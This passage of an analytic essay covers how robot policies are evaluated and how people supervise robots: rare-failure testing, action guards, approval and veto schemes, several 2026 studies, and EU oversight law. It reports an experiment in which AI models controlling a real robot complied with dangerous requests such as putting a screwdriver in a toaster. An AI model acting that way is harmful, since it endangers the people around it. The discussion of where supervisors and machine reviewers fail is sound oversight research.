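Comparing policies takes more runs than people may expect. Two other pancake policies succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and 11 of 17, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate an 11% chance that the second is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a procedure that reduces the work by evaluating results as they come in and using more information than whether each run succeeded. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones.

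Very rare failures require another method, because ordinary random testing would produce almost none. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) describes one that scores each simulated run by how close it comes to breaking a written rule, then keeps the worse half. It generates new runs with scores in that half's range, keeps the worse half of those, and repeats until the runs break the rule. If this takes ten halvings, the probability of failure is about 1 in 2¹⁰, or 0.1%.

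In a test with a simulated car and noisy sensors, the method estimated a failure rate of 0.5% from 13,449 simulations, and the same number of ordinary random simulations gave 0.4%. The agreement was much worse for a small plane with a noisy control surface landing on a wire. The method gave 0.026%, while 50,000 ordinary simulations gave 0.13%. An estimate five times too low could lead someone to approve an unsafe robot, so it makes sense to check the method on failures common enough to count in ordinary simulations. The method also needs a simulator and a correct description of the noise.

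### Checking every action

A program can also review each action just before the robot performs it. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for testing robots that includes such checks, called guards. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the guards can let each one through, change it, or reject it and end the run. One common guard keeps commands within the robot's operating limits, and another restricts how far the robot can move in one action. After each action, a separate program either continues the sequence or requests a new one from the policy, based on the latest sensor readings.

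Guards keep working when the policy reacts to something that was not in the preview, but a guard on movement doesn't check what the movement is for. Leet and colleagues gave six general-purpose AI models control of a real two-armed robot and asked each model to do several dangerous tasks, 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But when asked to put a screwdriver in a toaster, a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in a pot of water, no model refused more than once in the 20 trials of each task.

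The guard in this experiment kept the arm within its operating limits, but the arm could stay within those limits and still put a screwdriver in a toaster. A person who saw that in a preview would probably object at once. If a cup starts to slip during a run, a program is better placed to help, because the preview is over and a program can respond faster than a person.

### What a person can add to a success rate

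Two policies with similar success rates may fail in ways that matter very differently to the supervisor. In another test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. One mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar. The other picked it up every time but sometimes took it to the wrong place. If the robot were carrying a glass of hot tea, most people would much prefer the second kind of failure. The success criteria also allowed the robot to bump into other objects, which a supervisor might not accept in their own kitchen.

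A person watching a few previews can't tell a policy that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5%. It makes sense for programs to find and count the failures, and for people to judge examples of each kind. Scher and colleagues found three groups of noise that made the simulated car fail. One led to collisions, one to driving too slowly and one to both. A supervisor could learn more from watching one run from each group than from watching three random runs, which would probably all succeed.

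## Who decides once a policy can be inspected

Decision authority is the power to determine whether and how a robot carries out a behaviour. Suppose a robot carries hot tea around a hospital ward. A supervisor has authority over a run if the robot can't leave the kitchen without their approval, or if it has to obey when they refuse the run or change the route.

The authority to refuse a run or change a policy, the skill to judge the robot's behaviour well, and the duty to answer for what happens can belong to different people. A nurse may see in a preview that the tea will pass over a patient's bed but have no button for refusing the run. A manager who could order the supplier to change the policy may never have watched a preview. If the tea scalds someone, the hospital may still discipline the nurse because she was on duty.

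Authority can also be narrow or broad. The nurse might be able to cancel one cup of tea but have no say in whether the robot gets a new policy on Monday or may carry hot drinks at all.

People disagree about how inspection affects human authority over robots. The most hopeful view is that it returns authority to people, who can refuse or edit behaviour they would otherwise have discovered only as it happened. Others think that once people have examined a policy and found nothing wrong, they can supervise the robot less and let it act alone. Critics expect people to approve behaviour they can't properly judge and then take the blame when it goes wrong.

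### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers can share control of undersea vehicles, particularly their arms and sensors. Their ten levels of automation are still a common way to describe who decides. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale its best-known form, which is roughly this:

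| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
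| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The tea robot might find the cup and plan the route on its own, but wait for approval before it moves.

They judge a design mainly by how it affects its users' mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. They then consider factors such as the automation's reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be. Loss of skill is easy to overlook. A nurse who has approved previews for two years without carrying any tea may have become worse at judging how full a cup can safely be.

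More automation doesn't always mean less human control, though a single scale can suggest that it does. A robot that plans its whole route but lets the nurse redraw it gives her more control than one that follows a fixed route and has only a start button.

### Waiting for approval or acting unless vetoed

If nobody answers, the robot stays where it is at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

Let r be the probability that the supervisor answers in time, d the probability that a supervisor who answers objects to a faulty run, and f the probability that they object to a good one. If r is 70%, d is 60% and f is 5%, the results are:

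| | Robot waits for approval | Robot acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs that go ahead | r(1 − d) = 28% | 1 − rd = 58% |
| Good runs that go ahead | r(1 − f) = 66.5% | 1 − rf = 96.5% |

In both rows the difference is 30 percentage points, which is 1 − r, the share of proposals that nobody answers. If the supervisor always answers, the two arrangements give the same results, assuming people look equally carefully under both.

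Which is better depends on what should happen to the unanswered proposals. Let p be the share of runs that are faulty, H the cost of letting a faulty run go ahead, and W the cost of holding up a good one. Waiting for approval is better if

pH > (1 − p)W

With 2% of runs faulty, a faulty run therefore has to be more than 49 times as bad as a needless delay. Spilling hot tea on a patient is easily that bad, but putting a spoon in the wrong drawer probably isn't.

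Waiting for approval protects against an absent supervisor but not an inattentive one. Someone who presses "approve" without looking has an r of 100% and a d of zero, so every faulty run goes ahead.

### Approving a run and ignoring a warning

*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) describes X-OOHRI, a headset interface from Princeton University that works at level 5. The user gives an instruction by dragging a virtual copy of a real object to a new place. The system checks whether the robot can reach the object, fit its gripper around it and lift it. If any check fails, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach".

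The user can then choose a solution from a menu. With "Auto", the robot might move a basket that is in the way, and "Alternative" might suggest a bottle on a lower shelf. The headset previews the solution, and the robot acts only after the user confirms, even when it could have solved the problem by itself. The developers made the animations for complex cases by hand, so the preview doesn't always come from the robot's own planning.

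The menu also contains "Ignore", which makes the robot attempt the action despite the warning. This option is useful because a vision-language model estimates the objects' properties from pictures. Although 98.7% of its categorical answers were right in a test with 20 objects, it can misjudge things like the weight of an opaque bottle. A person who has just picked up the bottle can use "Ignore" to override a wrong estimate.

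But users can also press the same button when the warning is right. A book that falls off a high shelf does little harm, whereas a pan of hot oil could injure someone. It would make sense to let users ignore warnings that the robot may fail, but to let only someone with wider authority dismiss warnings about injury.

People do override limits they think make no sense. In an experiment described in Luebbers (2024), *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, a headset coloured parts of the floor red to show that they belonged to a robot. At one point the red areas unexpectedly cut off the way back. Five participants ignored the colours and walked back, while four waited for a path to open. Luebbers recommends warning people when they break such a rule, and telling them in advance what to do when the system behaves unexpectedly.

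Fourteen people tried X-OOHRI, and all completed their tasks, though four needed extra technical support. All agreed that it helped them understand what the robots could and couldn't do, and 13 agreed that it helped them know when to step in. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that they understood more than they would have with an ordinary screen.

The participants also never used a physical robot. In separate trials, a real robot completed 16 of 20 pick-and-place instructions given through the headset. A user who confirms an instruction therefore decides whether the robot attempts it, but the attempt may still fail.

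The menu limits the user's authority, because the user can only choose actions that the vision-language model has listed for an object. Seven participants later named menu actions they hadn't used, which suggests that they took the menu as a list of what the robots could do. If the model leaves out "carry with both hands", the user may never think to ask for it.

### A veto in the classroom

*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) tested SPARC, a method that works at level 6. A small humanoid robot helped children aged 8 to 10 with a game about food chains. The robot could congratulate a child, remind them of the rules, or move an animal towards its food, with 655 possible actions in all.

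At first, the robot did only what its teacher, a psychology PhD student, selected on a tablet. It learned from her choices and began to make suggestions. She could confirm a suggestion, cancel it or choose something else. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the suggestion after a short delay.

A veto seems reasonable here, because a badly timed "well done" does little harm and a late one is useless. But the veto kept the teacher busy. In one minute with the 23rd of 25 children, which the paper records in full, the robot made eight suggestions. She confirmed two, replaced two with other actions, and selected "wait" for the other four. She responded to seven of the eight within three seconds.

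Senft and colleagues expected her to accept more suggestions as the robot improved, but the numbers she accepted and refused stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions, as did the number of actions she started herself. She did say the work became easier. Judging by her diary, the robot made suggestions too often for her to evaluate each one properly. In an early session she wrote that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". Later she noted that she still tended to stop valid suggestions.

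### Letting the robot act alone

After those sessions, the robot worked with 25 other children, using what it had learned, and nobody supervised its choices. A third group of 25 had a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions. Children with the unsupervised robot tried about as many different correct pairings of animal and food as those with the supervised one, and more than those with the passive one. The three groups didn't differ in how much they learned, according to tests before and after the game.

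This is the best evidence here that supervision can prepare a robot to act alone. The teacher corrected the robot's suggestions in real situations, and the resulting policy worked about as well without her.

However, the teacher's decisions would have been a poor guide to when the robot was ready. If the researchers had waited for her to stop refusing suggestions, they might never have let the robot act alone, although it did well without her. A supervisor can also tire of vetoing and let more suggestions through, which makes the robot appear to have improved. In this study, the experiment's timetable, rather than the teacher, determined when the robot began to act alone.

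A hospital that wants to use approvals as evidence would have to check some of them. An independent reviewer could look at a random sample of approved and refused runs without knowing the supervisor's decisions. If the reviewer finds that 30% of refused runs were fine and 1% of approved ones were faulty, the hospital learns much more than it would from a falling number of refusals. The evidence would still apply only to similar conditions. Only one teacher trained the tutor, and its worst mistake was an unhelpful remark, so its results may not carry over to a hospital.

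### Approving a new version of a policy

Supervisors can also decide about a whole policy instead of one run. *RoboLineage* wouldn't tell a nurse whether tonight's tea is safe.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software for managing the cycle in which a team collects robot data, trains a policy, tests it and releases it. AI agents do much of this work and recommend whether to deploy a new version, hold it back, return to an old one or collect more data. An operator has to confirm any deployment or return to an old version.

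The recommendation comes with supporting evidence, known risks and the version to restore if something goes wrong. The software also records which runs went into the training data and who overruled which decision. If a robot starts spilling tea under a new policy, the team can trace what changed and who approved it.

The paper tests a related decision, whether a recorded run should go into the training data. The AI review agreed with a consensus of experts on 482 of 500 runs. It sent 74 runs to people, who changed the decision on 18. Of the 194 runs that the experts had rejected, about 4 would have entered the training data before anyone corrected them.

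Sending only uncertain cases to people cut the human part of the review from 59 minutes to 9 for a batch of 30 runs. But people now see mainly the cases the AI marks as uncertain, so if it is confidently wrong about a run, nobody may check that run. The workload could also become a problem again at a larger scale. If the same 15% of cases needed inspection, a fleet making 10,000 runs a day would produce about 1,480 cases, which would take 25 hours to review at one minute each.

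The experiments don't test the deployment decision separately, so they don't show whether operators would refuse a bad policy that the software recommends. Operators may find it hard to disagree with a confident recommendation, especially without independent evidence.

### Whether a robot should inform or recommend

A robot can tell people what it knows and leave the decision to them, or it can recommend a decision. Luebbers, who also led the work on ARC-LfD, compared the two approaches in a game similar to Minesweeper. Nineteen people wore headsets and searched a grid of 45 cardboard boxes for four virtual mines, with help from a virtual drone.

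Each person played three rounds. In one, arrows recommended where to go and which box to open. In another, colours showed how likely each box was to contain a mine. The last round had both.

The drone's sensor missed 1% of mines and raised a false alarm at 10% of empty boxes, so a recommendation could hide a lot of uncertainty. If all the boxes are equally likely to contain a mine at first, the probability after one alarm is

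(4 × 0.99) / (4 × 0.99 + 41 × 0.10) ≈ 49%

After a second alarm at the same box, the probability is about 91%, assuming the sensor's errors are independent. An arrow to the box could look the same in both cases, but the colours would show the difference.

| Display | Average time to finish | Moves that followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 seconds | 83% |
| Colours | 297 seconds | – |
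| Both | 237 seconds | 78% |

People were significantly faster with arrows and colours together than with colours alone. They also trusted the combination more than the arrows alone, and found it easier to interpret. Several said they disliked it when the arrows changed direction for no visible reason.

The round with both displays always came last, so practice may explain some of its advantage. The difference in how often people followed the recommendations was not significant. When people saw only the arrows, those who followed fewer of them needed more moves to finish. This relationship was absent when people also saw the colours, perhaps because they then had better reasons for disagreeing.

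This favours showing a supervisor who approves runs the evidence together with the recommendation. "Approve: 91% chance that the grasp will hold" is more useful than a green tick. However, the players were choosing their own next move and soon found out whether a box contained a mine, whereas a supervisor who approves a faulty policy may not learn about the mistake for weeks.

Asking for the supervisor's opinion before showing the recommendation may also help. This would take longer, but the supervisor would have to look at the preview first, and a disagreement with the recommendation would mark a run that deserves more attention.

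### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

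One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent a valve the command to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. A preview that assumes every grasp works could mislead a supervisor in much the same way.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning people in aviation from active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

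In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested whether approval gives people real control. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents and responded to air traffic control instructions. The automation could act on an instruction only with the pilot's consent, which corresponds to level 5. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

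The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, particularly under time pressure. They were worst at noticing problems with how the automation would carry out the instruction, especially when it did more than they expected.

This is strong evidence that consent doesn't prove control. The pilots were trained and had full authority to refuse, but they still approved actions they should have stopped. Someone supervising a robot could make the same mistake. If the tea robot also tidies the bedside table after putting down the cup, a nurse checking for spills may not notice that it will remove a patient's glasses. A preview could reduce this risk by highlighting anything the robot plans to do beyond the request.

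Previews may still be useful. Pilots in the experiment had to work out the consequences from cockpit displays, whereas a virtual arm in the real room directly shows some consequences, such as a collision with a lamp. But a preview can also raise trust without improving judgement, and people who check written rules may lean towards approval.

If the hospital saves each preview, an investigator can see whether the fault was visible, which could protect the supervising nurse. But the record also contains her approval, and a manager may find it easier to blame that than a fault in billions of weights.

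It is fairer to ask how many competent people would have caught the problem with the same display and the same amount of time. Suppose ten other nurses watch the saved preview during a normal shift, mixed in with many previews that show no problem, and six miss it. Then the procedure is mainly at fault, and disciplining the nurse who approved the run will do little to prevent the next accident. If all ten notice the problem at once, it is more reasonable to ask why she approved the run.

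I think inspection gives people real authority when they can refuse without anyone's permission, they have time to look, and the fault is the kind people usually notice. Without these conditions, the critics are right that an approval button mainly produces someone to blame. Editing adds to people's authority, since a supervisor who can only accept or refuse the whole run may accept a slightly bad route because patients are waiting for their tea.

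### When the robot doesn't wait

Inspection takes time, and much robotics research aims to reduce delays. Park, Jeong and Gong (2026), in *Premover*, describe a way for a VLA to start moving before the user has finished speaking. They found that speaking the instruction took about 55% of the total time in a standard set of simulated tasks.

Their system adds two small components to an existing VLA. One estimates which parts of the camera image the user's words so far refer to. The other estimates whether those words are enough for the robot to begin, and the robot starts once they have been judged enough for two updates in a row. If the user has said "pick the tomato on top of the drawer and", the object is clear but the destination isn't. The system can then compare the movements for several possible destinations and carry out only the part they have in common.

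On a real robot arm, five tasks took an average of 49.7 seconds this way, compared with 60.5 seconds when the robot waited for the full instruction. The success rates were 86% and 81%, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 trials each. When the robot started immediately, its success rate fell to 66% and the tasks took longer than when it waited.

The roughly 11 seconds saved is about how long people took to judge one motion in the headset experiment by Rosen and colleagues, so requiring approval for every instruction would cancel the saving.

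Moving early also weakens the user's authority over the instruction. People often put conditions at the end, as in "bring the tea to bed four, but only if she's awake". The component that decides when to start learned to recognise when the words are enough to identify the target and start moving, but not to predict whether the user is about to add a condition.

A compromise would be to let the robot make only harmless preparations before approval. While the nurse watches the preview, it could turn towards the cup or raise an empty gripper, but not pick up anything hot. The movements in Park and colleagues' system that suit every likely destination are a natural starting point, though they aren't necessarily harmless, since the robot can still knock over a vase while making them.

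### Machine reviewers

If people are too slow to inspect every action, another program can do it. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a general-purpose AI model preview its own actions. The model proposes a position for the gripper. The system then shows a translucent robot in that position from several angles and reports whether a planner can find a way to reach it. The model can revise the proposal repeatedly within a fixed budget, or hand it to a second agent for adjustment. The robot can move only if the proposal has a workable plan.

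In one example, the planner couldn't reach a proposed grasp. Before the robot moved, the second agent rotated the proposed gripper pose until the planner could reach it, and the main agent then moved the pose closer to the handle.

The system succeeded in 75.6% of simulated tasks with a library of skills learned from demonstrations, and in 28.9% without it. An earlier system using the same AI model, also without such skills, succeeded in 6.7%. Zhang and colleagues credit previews with part of the improvement, but their system also has better camera views and other ways to correct mistakes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of previews.

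The model chooses the action, reviews the preview and approves it, so the system works without a human decision. Its review is good at catching positions the arm can't reach, but much less suited to catching a bad task, because the same model has already accepted the task. If it has mistaken the sugar jar for the bowl, it may approve a preview of water pouring into the sugar.

People can use the same interface to see the same views, preview an action, and either change it or carry it out. The system can learn from their corrections. A hospital could therefore let the model handle routine movements and require a nurse's approval for hot drinks.

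Adding a person to a machine reviewer helps less if the person relies on the machine. Suppose the machine catches 80% of faults and an attentive nurse catches 60% of those that remain. Only 8% of faults get past both. If she looks less carefully because the machine has already approved the run, and catches 30% instead, the figure rises to 14%. If she misses every fault the machine misses, she adds nothing and 20% get through. A nurse should therefore concentrate on information the machine is least likely to have, such as that the patient in bed four has a tremor and can't hold a full cup.

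### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
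- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These measures have to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A preview could help with several of them, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action a robot takes. A robot might comply if it acts unless a person vetoes the action, or even if it acts freely but has a good stop button.

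Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that puts a nurse in charge of such a robot but gives her no power to refuse a run would have trouble meeting this requirement.

Many robot policies may fall outside these rules. AI in a machine generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or the regulated product itself, and the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Learned software that stops an arm when someone comes close could qualify, while a policy that only pours tea might not.

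The EU AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products, such as machines, do not yet apply in December 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set their starting date at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, the original date was 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Organisations with either kind of system should check the current text of the Act for the dates.

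The EU Machinery Regulation, which will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring a preview. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy must communicate to operators, in an understandable way, what they are going to do and why. It must also be possible to correct such a machine at all times, and its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space.

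It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. The requirement to explain a planned action also leaves open whether the stated reason must be the real one.

The Regulation provides for a supervisor who receives information remotely from an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisory function only lets this person start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. A nurse with these powers could keep the tea robot in the kitchen, but would need a separate interface to change its route.
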